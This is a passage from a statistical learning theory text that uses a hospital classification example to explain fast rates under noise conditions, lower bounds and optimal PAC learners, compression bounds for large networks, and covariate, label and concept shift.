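The slow rate is a worst case in which P may change with n. In the example with the cut-off at 95, the shift in P had to shrink like 1/√n for ERM to keep choosing the wrong threshold. If P is fixed, either one threshold is better by a fixed amount and ERM will almost certainly choose it given enough patients, or the thresholds tie exactly and the choice doesn't affect the risk. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) proves more generally that, for any class of finite VC dimension and any fixed P, ERM's excess risk eventually shrinks faster than 1/√n. The theorem does not give a sample size that works for every P, so the hospital cannot use it to derive a guarantee for its 10,000 patients.

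### Localisation

The VC bound of the first section controls the gap for every classifier in the class, including very bad ones that ERM will almost never choose. Localisation restricts the analysis to classifiers close to the best one. Let φ(r) be the largest amount, on average over samples, by which the difference in training error between two classifiers departs from the difference in their risks, when both have excess risk at most r. If φ(r) is much smaller than r, chance alone can rarely make a classifier with excess risk r look as good as g. We can therefore lower r until the two quantities meet. Under the Bernstein condition, up to constants and logarithms, they meet where

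√( d r^β / n ) = r, that is, r = (d/n)^(1/(2−β))

This is the same rate as before, but localisation also works for classes that VC dimension describes badly, because φ can reflect how many distinct classifiers there are near g under the actual P.

The hospital knows neither P nor g, so it cannot compute φ. Arlot and Bartlett (2011), in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*, describe an estimate due to Koltchinskii, the local Rademacher complexity. It uses the random signs of the Rademacher penalty but is computed only over classifiers whose training error is within a multiple of r of the lowest. The penalty is the value of r at which the estimate equals r. It is slower to compute than an ordinary resampling penalty, and Arlot and Bartlett add that the theoretical values of its constants are "certainly too large for practical application".

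### Fast rates for support vector machines

For a fixed λ, the SVM bound in the previous section had a remainder of order 1/√n multiplied by the largest possible hinge loss, which grows as λ shrinks. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *An Oracle Inequality for Clipped Regularized Risk Minimizers*, improve both the rate and the multiplier. They first clip the score to the interval [−1, 1]. Clipping never increases the hinge loss and keeps it between 0 and 2 for any λ.

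They then make two assumptions. The excess hinge loss must satisfy a Bernstein condition with exponent β, measured against the best of all functions and not merely the best that the kernel generates. The kernel's functions must also be simple enough that the logarithm of the number of balls of radius s needed to cover those of norm at most 1 grows no faster than a s^(−2c), with c between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−τ), the clipped SVM's expected hinge loss then exceeds the lowest possible by at most

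8A(λ) + ( Ka/(λ^c n) )^(1/(2−β−c(1−β))) + 5( 32vτ/n )^(1/(2−β)) + terms of order 1/n

A(λ) is the approximation part, now also measured against the best of all functions, v is the constant in the Bernstein condition, and K depends on c and v. The proof solves a self-referring bound like the one above. The constants are large again. With v = 1, τ = 4 and 10,000 patients, the third term is 0.57 for β = 0 and 0.064 for β = 1, and one of the terms of order 1/n adds 0.056. With a million patients and β = 1, these two terms total about 0.0012.

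For Gaussian kernels, which measure similarity by distance, they turn this into a rate that depends on the margin exponent α and a "geometric noise exponent" G, which is large when few clearly labelled patients are close to the boundary between the two labels. The excess risk over the Bayes classifier shrinks almost as fast as n^(−G(α+1)/(G(α+2)+α+1)). If α = 1, this is n^(−0.4) for G = 1 and about n^(−0.57) for G = 4, and G must exceed 2 for the SVM's excess risk to shrink faster than 1/√n. A noise condition alone is not enough for a fast rate here because the kernel also has to approximate the Bayes classifier well.

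Blanchard and colleagues assume instead that η(x) stays at least η₀ away from 1/2 for every x, and that k(x, x) is bounded. Unlike Massart's condition, this does not require the kernel to generate the Bayes classifier. A kernel usually cannot do so, because its functions are typically continuous and the Bayes classifier is discontinuous. Dropping this requirement introduces the factor of 2 mentioned earlier. The user does not need to know η₀, since it appears only in the remainder and not in the penalty.

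Their minimum penalty shrinks faster than 1/√n. For one family of kernels on a circle, it is of order n^(−2s/(2s+1)), where a larger s means a smoother kernel, so s = 2 gives n^(−4/5). One version of the theorem, based on the kernel's spectrum, also requires η(x) to stay at least a known distance η₁ from 0 and 1. Blanchard and colleagues see no deep reason for this requirement but could not remove it. They note that the user can enforce it by flipping a small share of the training labels, which makes η₀ smaller.

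According to Steinwart and colleagues, the assumption that the conditional class probability stays a fixed distance from 1/2 for every input "is rarely met in practice". Their theorem covers every β, but the best λ and kernel width depend on unknown exponents.

### Adapting to an unknown exponent

ERM over a single fixed class does not use β, and its excess risk is smaller when β is larger. Not knowing β becomes a problem when the hospital selects among classes. A penalty of order √(d/n) is large enough for every β but can lead to a slow rate even when β = 1, while a penalty of order d/n is too small if β = 0.

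Steinwart and colleagues choose λ and the kernel width by hold-out selection. They fit SVMs on half the data for a grid of up to n⁴ combinations of the two, then keep the combination whose clipped scores have the lowest hinge loss on the other half. This procedure attains the same rates as the best choice of λ and width, without using the exponents.

Whether a penalty could do the same was an open question until Tsybakov and van de Geer (2005), in *Square Root Penalty*, answered it for one family of classifiers. The input space is a cube, and each classifier predicts 1 on one side of a surface that is the graph of a function. They write this function as a sum of wavelets, which are small waves at successively finer scales. At each scale they sum the absolute values of the coefficients, take the square root and multiply by a weight that grows with fineness. The penalty is the total over all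 scales, multiplied by a constant times √((ln n)⁴/n). They use the square root because chance differences in training error between two classifiers grow like the square root of the probability that they disagree, and the coefficients control that probability.

The penalty doesn't depend on β or the smoothness of the true boundary, yet the classifier attains the optimal rate for both, up to logarithms. For surfaces that form a VC class, the rate is ((ln n)⁴/n)^(1/(2−β)). The theorem requires the density of the inputs to lie between two positive constants. The logarithm is also a serious limitation, because (ln n)⁴/n is about 0.72 for 10,000 patients and still 0.036 for a million, before any constants. Tsybakov and van de Geer present the result as a statement about rates, and it guarantees little at ordinary sample sizes.

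Arlot and Bartlett consider a harder form of adaptation, in which each class may have its own noise condition. A small class may satisfy a Bernstein-type condition with β = 1 even when a larger one does not, and an ideal procedure would use this. They show that such adaptation is possible if the classes are nested, each containing the one before it. A penalty of 7/2 times the local Rademacher complexity then achieves it without knowledge of the noise conditions, even if the Bayes classifier is in none of the classes.

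If the classes are not nested, no selection rule satisfies the adaptive oracle inequality for every distribution. Arlot and Bartlett prove this with just two classes, each containing a single classifier. For every n and every selection rule, including randomised ones, there is a distribution for which, with at least a fixed probability, the rule's excess risk over the Bayes classifier exceeds the inequality's bound by a factor of a constant times √n/ln n. The oracle is given the better class, but a selection rule has to find it from the data. Suppose one classifier is within about 1/n of the Bayes risk, the other is worse by about 1/√n, and they often disagree. The data cannot reliably show which is better, so any rule sometimes makes an error of order 1/√n, while the oracle's is of order (ln n)/n. The hospital could make the classes nested by merging them, but this does not help without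 prior knowledge of which class should come first.

The impossibility result is consistent with the success of hold-out selection because Steinwart and colleagues assume a single noise condition that holds for all functions. Arlot and Bartlett agree that several methods adapt in that case.

### Plug-in rules that beat 1/n

ERM searches for a good boundary directly, whereas a plug-in rule first estimates η(x) and then predicts 1 wherever the estimate is at least 1/2. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) showed that plug-in rules need not be inferior to ERM and that rates faster than 1/n are possible, contrary to what many researchers had conjectured.

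They assume that η is smooth, with a smoothness exponent s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), that inputs have k coordinates, and that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants wherever it is not zero. A good estimator then has a typical error of order e = n^(−s/(2s+k)) at each input. The plug-in rule goes wrong mainly where η is within about e of 1/2. By the margin condition, such inputs have probability of order e^α, and a wrong label there costs at most about 2e. The excess risk over the Bayes classifier is therefore of order e^(1+α), or

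n^( −s(1+α)/(2s+k) )

This rate is faster than 1/√n if αs > k/2 and faster than 1/n if (α − 1)s > k. Audibert and Tsybakov's example of the second case has inputs spread evenly over a three-dimensional ball, with η(x) equal to 1/2 minus a multiple of the squared distance from the centre. Here α = 3/2 and s can be as large as we like, so the rate's exponent can approach 1.25.

In this example η touches 1/2 at a single point and is lower everywhere else, so the Bayes classifier almost always predicts 0. This is typical of problems with rates faster than 1/n, because a very smooth η cannot pass through 1/2 abruptly. It stays near 1/2 over some distance, which limits α. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that, under their assumptions, a rate faster than 1/n is impossible if η crosses from below 1/2 to above it anywhere inside the region where inputs occur.

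If η always differs from 1/2 by at least some fixed amount, the plug-in rule's excess risk falls exponentially in n. Since η is continuous, this essentially requires a gap with no inputs between the region where label 1 is more probable and the region where label 0 is, as if the hospital never saw a reading between 88 and 92. Both results also depend on the lower limit on the density. Without it, the best possible rate is n^(−(1+α)s/((2+α)s+k)), which is always slower than 1/n.

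### Checking the condition

A hospital that wants to quote a fast rate needs to know that its distribution satisfies the noise condition. It cannot determine this from the sample without further assumptions. If no two patients have the same reading, each reading comes with only one label, so labels that are 1 with probability 0.8 look exactly like labels that follow some complicated noiseless rule. Assuming that η is smooth or restricting the class removes only part of this ambiguity. Arlot and Bartlett deduce from their impossibility theorem that no estimator is accurate enough for every P when estimating the variance of the difference in error between each class's best classifier and the Bayes classifier.

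A more limited check is possible if the hospital assumes more. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient test for Massart noise. It applies to Gaussian inputs and halfspaces, which are classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary. The test must accept data that come from this model. Whenever it accepts, the learner also outputs a certificate that its classifier is close to optimal. Acceptance therefore guarantees the result that the noise condition was meant to deliver, although it does not prove that the condition holds. Goel and colleagues also prove that learning with such a test can be harder than learning under the noise assumption alone. The original test covers boundaries through the origin, and the preprint *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) addresses boundaries in any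 position.

Some losses allow fast rates without a noise condition. Van Erven and colleagues recall that for squared loss over a convex class, learners can reach a rate of order 1/n for every distribution. This does not hold for a class of classifiers with the error-counting loss, as the example with the cut-off at 95 shows.

When a hospital establishes the noise condition for its own patients, the result applies only to their distribution P. Suppose η is linear near a reading of 90, where it crosses 1/2, and readings are spread evenly around 90, so that β = 1/2. At a second hospital, each reading means the same, so η is unchanged, but readings crowd around 90. The share within t of 90 is proportional to √t instead of t, which gives α = 1/2 and β = 1/3. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, training on the second hospital's own patients gives a rate of 0.016 instead of 0.01. Theorems that combine data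 from two distributions therefore need to allow for different noise exponents.

Convergence rates can differ between groups of patients within one hospital. The preprint *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) states a Bernstein condition separately for each group and constructs one randomised predictor with a guarantee for every group. Groups that satisfy the condition get a fast rate, and the others get a slow one.

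## How close empirical risk minimisation comes to the best possible learner

The bounds so far limit how badly ERM can do, but they don't show whether another learner could do better with the same n patients. To settle that, we need a lower bound showing that, for every learner, there is some distribution P on which its excess risk is at least a stated amount.

### What no learner can avoid

Suppose 80 per cent of patients certainly have label 0. The other 20 per cent fall into ten groups of equal size. In each group, the more likely label has probability 0.535, but the hospital does not know which label that is. Its class contains all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten groups, so d = 10, and the best of them has a risk of 0.2 × 0.465 = 0.093.

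Of 10,000 recorded patients, about 200 come from each group, and in about one group in six the less probable label appears more often by chance. If all 1,024 cases are equally likely, no learner can do better than one that predicts the majority label recorded in each group. Each group that this learner gets wrong adds 0.02 × 0.07 = 0.0014 to the risk, so its excess risk is about 0.002 on average. Every learner therefore has an excess risk of at least about 0.002 in at least one of the 1,024 cases.

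The same construction works for other values of L*, the lowest risk in the class. If the groups make up a share of about 2L* of all patients, each has about 2L*n/d recorded patients, which is too few to detect a bias much smaller than √(d/(L*n)). Multiplying this bias by the share gives an unavoidable excess risk of order √(L*d/n). When L* = 0 this term vanishes, but rare groups still cause errors. If each of d groups has probability 1/n, each is absent from the sample with probability about 0.37, in which case the learner can only guess its label. These guesses add an excess risk proportional to d/n.

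Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, combine older results of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi into a single bound. For some constant c > 0 and every learner, there are a class of VC dimension d and a distribution on which, with probability at least δ, the excess risk is at least

c · [ √( L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ]

With d = 10, n = 10,000, and c and δ left out, this is 0.011 for L* = 0.1, 0.002 for L* = 0.001, and 0.001 for L* = 0. A Bernstein condition permits faster rates because it excludes the distributions used in the argument.

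### A logarithm that ERM cannot avoid

When L* is a fixed number such as 0.1, ERM matches this lower bound up to a constant. For small L*, the known bound for ERM is larger by a factor of √ln(1/L*) in the first term and ln(n/d) in the second. In the realisable case, the standard bound on ERM's risk is

2 [ d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ) ] / n

which is 0.026 for d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, while d/n is 0.001.

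Part of this difference is real. Suppose patients come from 1,401 villages, and each classifier in the class flags one village, predicting 1 for its patients and 0 for all others, so d = 1. The correct classifier flags a village that never sends a patient, while the other 1,400 send equal numbers. All the recorded labels are 0, so ERM must flag a village missing from the records. In a sample of n = 10,000 patients, an average of 1.1 of the other 1,400 villages are also missing, and they look the same in the records as the correct one. If ERM picks the first missing village on a fixed list, and the correct one is last, it chooses wrongly about two times in three and then mislabels 1 patient in 1,400. Its expected risk is about 0.0005, or five times 1/n. With about n/ln n villages, the risk is of order (ln n)/n.

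A proper learner must output a member of the class, so it always flags a village, whereas an improper learner can predict 0 for everybody and make no errors. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, credits Bousquet and colleagues with showing that, for every VC dimension, there are classes for which no proper learner avoids the logarithmic factor. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy showed that ERM is also suboptimal when the bound has to hold for every value of L*.

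A majority vote finds the better answer without using any information about villages. The method splits the 10,000 patients into three blocks, runs ERM on each, and takes the majority vote of the three classifiers. Each block misses about 130 villages, so with the same fixed list, any two of the three classifiers flag the same wrong village only about one time in twenty. A village that only one classifier flags is outvoted. The expected risk falls to about 0.0001, even though each classifier was trained on only a third of the data.

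### Optimal learners by majority vote

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gave the first learner to match the lower bound in the realisable case. The learner takes a majority vote over about n^0.79 classifiers, each fitted by ERM to a carefully chosen two-thirds of the data. For 10,000 patients, it runs ERM about 1,480 times. Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging, a much older heuristic, is also optimal. Bagging runs ERM on random samples drawn with replacement from the data, and his theorem requires 18 ln(2n/δ) of them, or 233 in this example. Høgsgaard's learner runs ERM on only 550d patients at a time, which helps when ERM's running time rises steeply with sample size.

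Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, showed that a majority vote of three classifiers, each trained on a separate block of the data, achieves the optimal expected risk. The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong. Suppose the first classifier errs on a share r of patients. The second block contains about rn/3 such patients, and the second classifier labels all of them correctly, so its error rate among such patients is at most about (d/(rn)) ln(rn/d). Multiplying by r shows that both classifiers err on at most about (d/n) ln(rn/d) of all patients. Since r is at most of order (d/n) ln(n/d), this argument gives a bound of order (d/n) ln ln(n/d), which is within a factor of ln ln(n/d) of the optimal rate.

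Aden-Ali and colleagues' high-probability bound still contained a doubly logarithmic factor of this kind, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy prove the conjecture in a June 2026 preprint, *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's risk is at most 10⁷ (d + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this bound is below 1 only with more than about 130 million patients.

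### An optimal learner for every L*

Voting does not extend directly to positive L*. If three classifiers each have risk 0.1, their majority vote can have risk as high as 0.15, which happens when exactly two of them share each error. This factor of 1.5 only changes the constant in the bound when L* = 0, but when L* = 0.1 it can add 0.05 to the risk, however much data there is. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy came close to the best possible bound in 2024 with a different learner. Their bound had an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d) in the second term, which is about 15,700 for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

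Mathiasen and colleagues' preprint, from August 2026, removes it. Their learner is improper, uses neither L* nor δ, and has an excess risk of at most

2 × 10⁸ · [ √( L*(d + ln(48/δ))/n ) + (d + ln(48/δ))/n ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts from leave-one-out prediction, in which the learner sees all n inputs and all labels except one, and predicts the missing label. If it does this for each patient in turn, the fraction it gets wrong equals, on average over samples, the risk of a classifier trained on n − 1 patients. The argument then has four steps.

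1. Treat every possible labelling of the n patients as a corner of a cube, and join two corners by an edge if they differ in one label. Hiding a label leaves two candidate corners, the ends of an edge, so a leave-one-out rule amounts to choosing one end of every edge. Its number of mistakes is the number of edges at the true corner for which it chose the other end.
2. If the class had a single classifier, choosing the end that agrees with it would give exactly as many mistakes as that classifier makes. For a larger class, draw a random half of the patients, leaving out the one with the hidden label, and run ERM on that half. The prediction for the hidden label can't depend on which end is true. Averaging over all such halves divides each edge between its two ends in shares that add up to 1.
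3. Let k be the smallest number of training errors in the class. The shares that count as mistakes at the true corner add up to at most k + 60√(dn). A similar bound holds for any subset of the edges, and with it Mathiasen and colleagues replace n by k in the square root. A matching theorem then turns the shares into definite choices, with at most k + 120√(dk) + 7202d mistakes.
4. This controls the average, but not yet the probability of an unlucky sample. The learner therefore averages the predictors trained on growing portions of the data, and uses a separate third of the patients to choose the cut-off that turns the average into a label.

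The coefficient of k in step 3 has to be exactly 1. Long used the same cube in the 1990s, but with a coefficient of 15, which would turn a best risk of 0.05 into a guarantee of 0.75.

The theorem settles the rate, but its bound is of almost no use for 10,000 patients. With L* = 0.1, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the excess risk falls below 1 only when n passes about 7 × 10¹⁶. The VC bound for plain ERM, in the form given in the first section, falls below 1 at about 2,500 patients and is 0.54 at 10,000. The theorem's bound is smaller than the VC bound only once ln n reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴. Its constants come from the proof, and the learner may do far better than they suggest. However, the learner is hard to run, because for 10,000 patients the cube has 2^10,000 corners.

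Under further assumptions, a learner may also do better than one that matches the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026, preprint) assumes that each input always has the same label, though the labelling rule may lie outside the class. If any two classifiers in the class disagree on at most K inputs, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of ε is of order K^(1/3)/ε, up to logarithms, when d and δ are held constant. The earlier bound was K/ε. The paper's learner combines ERM with memorised labels, which are never wrong in this setting. For some classes in which classifiers can disagree on infinitely many inputs, the number is still of order d/ε², as it is with noisy labels.

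### Selecting one classifier or averaging several

With some losses, ERM falls short of the best possible procedure by much more than a logarithmic factor. Lecué (2007), in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, considers how close a procedure can come to the best classifier on a finite list of M. For the error-counting loss and the hinge loss, the best possible gap is of order √((ln M)/n), and ERM attains it. For more strongly curved losses, such as the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−y f(x))), the best possible gap is of order (ln M)/n. But for some lists and distributions, ERM's gap is still of order √((ln M)/n), as with squared loss earlier. The same is true of penalised ERM if its penalties are at most a small multiple of √((ln M)/n).

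The procedure that attains the faster rate takes a weighted average of all M scores. A classifier's weight is exp(−T/b), where T is its total training loss and b is a constant that depends on the loss. The procedure computes this average using the first patient, then the first two, and so on up to all n, and averages the results. For the logistic loss, b is about 3.9, and the procedure's expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier on the list by at most b(ln M)/n. With M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0027, which is small enough to be useful, compared with 0.026 for √((ln M)/n).

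Averaging helps because, with a curved loss, an intermediate score has a lower expected loss when both labels are equally likely. Suppose two classifiers disagree on some patients and each is right half the time. On these patients, a score of +1 or −1 has an expected logistic loss of 1.17, while the average score of 0 has a loss of 1. ERM must choose one of the two classifiers. A margin condition with β below 1 does not remove this disadvantage, since in Lecué's example the Bayes classifier is not on the list. If the hospital only counts errors, however, ERM over a finite list is still optimal up to a constant in the worst case. Lecué remarks that ERM is then usually impractical to compute, and that it is suboptimal for most losses that are easy to minimise.

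### Rates when the distribution stays fixed

In the ten-group example, the bias that defeats every learner shrinks as n grows, so the worst distribution changes with n. The theory of universal rates instead fixes P and then lets n increase, as in the earlier result that ERM eventually beats 1/√n for any class of finite VC dimension. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, preprint, January 2026) determines what the best learner can achieve in this setting.

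Their classification depends on a guessing game. An opponent repeatedly names an input and chooses its label, as long as some classifier in the class agrees with all the labels so far. The class has an infinite Littlestone tree if the opponent can plan the inputs so that the game can continue forever, whichever labels come up. Real-valued thresholds have such a tree because the opponent can keep halving the interval in which the threshold may lie. Thresholds restricted to positive whole numbers don't, because a rule with threshold a predicts 1 only for readings below a. If a reading of 90 has label 0, a is at most 90, and only finitely many candidates are left. A VCL tree is similar, but each step names one more input than the step before, and every way of labelling those inputs must remain possible.

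| Class | Best learner | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, finite d, no infinite Littlestone tree | almost exponential | faster than 1/√n |
| Finite d, infinite Littlestone tree | faster than 1/√n | faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite d, no infinite Littlestone tree | almost exponential | arbitrarily slow |
| Infinite d, infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | faster than 1/√n | arbitrarily slow |
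| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The entries for ERM assume the worst way of breaking ties between classifiers with equal empirical risk. An entry of "faster than 1/√n" cannot be made more precise, because for any specific rate faster than 1/√n, there is a distribution on which the excess risk shrinks more slowly than that rate.

ERM can therefore be much worse than the best learner even when d is finite. With infinitely many villages in the earlier example, ERM's rate in the realisable case is (ln n)/n, while the best learner's is exponential. The fourth and fifth rows include classes for which no guarantee can hold for all P at once. The constants depend on P, as in the earlier result for ERM.

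### Numerical bounds for large neural networks

For large neural networks, the classical bounds are usually vacuous, meaning they exceed the worst possible loss. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a preprint, attributes this for language models to their very large number of parameters. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters is one of 2^(16 billion) possible networks, so the finite-class formula gives a gap below 1 only with more than 5.5 billion examples.

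Compression bounds count the bits needed to describe the trained network. Before seeing the data, the user fixes a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the code for h, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

R_P(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( [ L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / 2n )

The proof is a union bound that gives each classifier h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(h)), and the condition on the codewords keeps the total at most δ. A large network with a short description can therefore have a small gap. Compression bounds are special cases of PAC-Bayes bounds. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the user fixes a prior distribution over classifiers in advance, and the penalty grows with the divergence between this prior and the learner's final distribution.

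A shorter code gives a tighter bound. Storing the parameters at reduced precision, known as quantisation, takes about 4 bits per parameter, however little the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026 preprint) encodes the training process instead. A "teacher" network trains on real text. A "student" network generates candidate training samples from a shared random seed, and the teacher selects one so that the selected sample follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on it, and the process repeats. Anyone with the seed can rebuild the student from the list of selections, so the code needs to contain only that list. When the two networks' distributions are similar, almost any candidate will do, and recording the selection takes very few bits.

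For language models of up to about a billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, Qiu and colleagues report codes of about 1 bit per parameter. For such models the bound adds to the average training loss per token a penalty of

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

where C is the code length per training token, multiplied by ln 2, V is the size of the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies. At exactly 1 bit per parameter C is 0.035, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 the penalty comes to 0.64 + 0.19Σ. At 4 bits it is 2.0 + 0.37Σ. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so either penalty can leave an informative bound. Qiu and colleagues' bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit quantisation, even if quantisation is assumed to cost no accuracy, and they improve as models grow. When the models repeatedly trained on the same 100 million tokens, the bound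 was lowest after about one pass.

The guarantee covers the student, but a developer would normally deploy the teacher. It applies to a slightly smoothed loss per token, not to the rate of wrong answers on any task. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code, because producing it can take time exponential in the divergence between the two networks.

Later stages of training need their own bounds. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a preprint, gives bounds for models that a developer trains further on tasks with checkable answers. Because the original model is fixed before the new data arrive, the code only has to describe the change in the parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* keeps the parameters fixed and bounds the gap for a chosen prompt. Twenty arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000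 take 312 bits to encode. With 100 examples, that gives a gap of 1.05, so even this bound can be vacuous. If a prior that favours plausible prompts reduced the code to 60 bits, the gap would be 0.47.

A held-out test set gives a much tighter bound. The gap of 0.014 for 10,000 examples, given in the first section, holds for a network of any size. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a network with a low training loss also does well on new data. Neither bound applies to data from another distribution.

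## Kinds of distribution shift and what must link training to test data

The bounds so far hold for R_P, but a hospital that moves its classifier to a new ward with distribution Q needs to know R_Q. It can bound the difference between R_P and R_Q only by assuming that something about the data has stayed the same.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose the hospital records readings only as low or high, and its classifier predicts 1 for low readings. Out of 1,000 patients from P, it typically mislabels 80 with low readings who do not need intensive care and 80 with high readings who do, so its risk R_P is 0.16.

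Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Here the new ward receives more patients with low readings:

| Reading | Patients under P | With label 1 | Patients under Q | With label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 120 (60%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |
| High | 800 | 80 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

The classifier now mislabels 200 patients with low readings and 50 with high readings, so R_Q is 0.25. Its error rate at each reading is the same as before, but the reading with the higher error rate has become more common.

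Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same. During an epidemic, for instance, more patients may need intensive care, but those who do have the same mix of readings as before:

| Label | Patients under P | With low reading | Patients under Q | With low reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
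| 0 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |

The classifier mislabels 160 of the patients with label 1 and 60 of those with label 0, so R_Q is 0.22. The share of patients with low readings who need intensive care has also risen, from 60 per cent to 80 per cent (240 of 300). If 900 of the 1,000 patients needed intensive care, 360 of the 450 with high readings would need it, and the best rule would predict 1 for everybody.

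Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. The ward might give oxygen to everyone with a low reading, so that fewer of them get worse:

| Reading | Patients under P | With label 1 | Patients under Q | With label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| High | 800 | 80 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |

R_Q is now 0.23, while a rule that predicts 0 for everybody would have a risk of only 0.13.

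Covariate shift never changes the Bayes classifier's prediction for a given reading, but it can change which classifier is best within a restricted class. In the earlier example where patients below 90 or above 95 need intensive care, thresholds of 90 and 100 were equally good. If the new ward has more patients above 95, 100 becomes the better threshold.

### The step of the proof that fails

Take the proof of Hoeffding's inequality from the first section and write R_Q(h) wherever it has R_P(h). Markov's inequality still holds, and so does the step that uses independence. The step that fails is the one that applies Hoeffding's lemma, because the lemma's cap of exp(λ²/8n²) is valid only for a term whose average is zero. Each patient's term now has an average of (R_Q(h) − R_P(h))/n. This adds a factor of exp(λ(R_Q(h) − R_P(h))) to the whole product, and the proof ends with

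Pr( R_Q(h) − R̂(h) ≥ [R_Q(h) − R_P(h)] + ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

This is the old inequality for R_P with R_Q(h) − R_P(h) added to both sides inside the probability. In all three tables, the training error on 10,000 patients is within 0.014 of 0.16 with probability at least 0.95. More patients would bring it closer to 0.16, not to the risk in the ward, which is 0.25, 0.22 or 0.23 depending on the table.

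The argument for ERM fails in the same place. Its middle step, that ĥ has the fewest training errors, is still true, but both outer steps compare training error with risk. Let Y be the largest difference between R_P(h) and R_Q(h) for any classifier in the class. Each outer step now costs up to Y more, which gives

R_Q(ĥ) ≤ (lowest target risk in the class) + 2ε + 2Y

*Help Me Help You* (2024) lists Y as an existing measure of shift, called the Y-discrepancy, and credits it to Mohri and Medina. The hospital cannot estimate Y without labels from the new ward. Unlabelled readings are usually much easier to get, so researchers have looked for assumptions under which labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are enough.

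### Similar inputs with unknown labels

Covariate shift is the most common of these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that it is not enough to guarantee successful domain adaptation, even when the source and target input distributions are almost the same as measured using the hypothesis class.

Their construction alternates source and target inputs along a line. Suppose there are 10,000 possible readings, from 0.01 to 100.00. Source patients have only readings that end in an odd digit, and all have label 0. Target patients have only readings that end in an even digit. Within each group, all readings are equally likely. The shares of the two groups that fall in any interval of readings differ by at most 1/5,000. Covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are, because no reading occurs in both groups and so the label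 probabilities can't conflict.

Now suppose that every target patient has label 0 in one possible ward, A, and label 1 in another, B. The class of thresholds contains a perfect classifier for each ward. But a learner that sees only labelled source patients and unlabelled target readings receives data with the same distribution in both wards. Any classifier it outputs is right in one ward exactly where it is wrong in the other, so its two risks add up to 1. For every sample, the risk is therefore at least 1/2 in at least one ward. Since the samples have the same distribution in both, in one of the wards the learner has a risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. This holds for every learner and sample size, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues extend the result to any class of finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs.

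It is unrealistic that the source and target never share a reading, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving every reading a tiny probability under both distributions would not change the phenomenon. A large enough source sample would then eventually reveal the labels at even readings, but the size needed depends on the number of possible readings. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related and with a small class that contains a perfect target classifier. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, while the labelled source sample needs only the usual size for the VC dimension.

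Covariate shift is also hard to check, for the same reason as the noise conditions. If no two patients have identical records, any labels in the two samples are compatible with it. The assumption requires each input to have the same label probabilities in training and test data, but it allows those probabilities to change abruptly from one input to the next. The construction uses these abrupt changes.

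Another assumption is that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions. This is still not enough, even combined with covariate shift, if the input distributions differ. Suppose the lowest 97 per cent of source readings have label 1, the next 2 per cent have label 0, and the top 1 per cent have label 1 and end in odd digits. All target readings are in the top range and end in even digits. If the target labels are all 1, a classifier that always predicts 1 has a source risk of 0.02 and no target risk. If they are all 0, a classifier that predicts 1 only for the lowest 97 per cent has a source risk of 0.01 and no target risk. A good joint classifier exists in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

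### A bound from input distance and joint error

Similar inputs and a good joint classifier do suffice when they hold together. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier h in the class,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D + J

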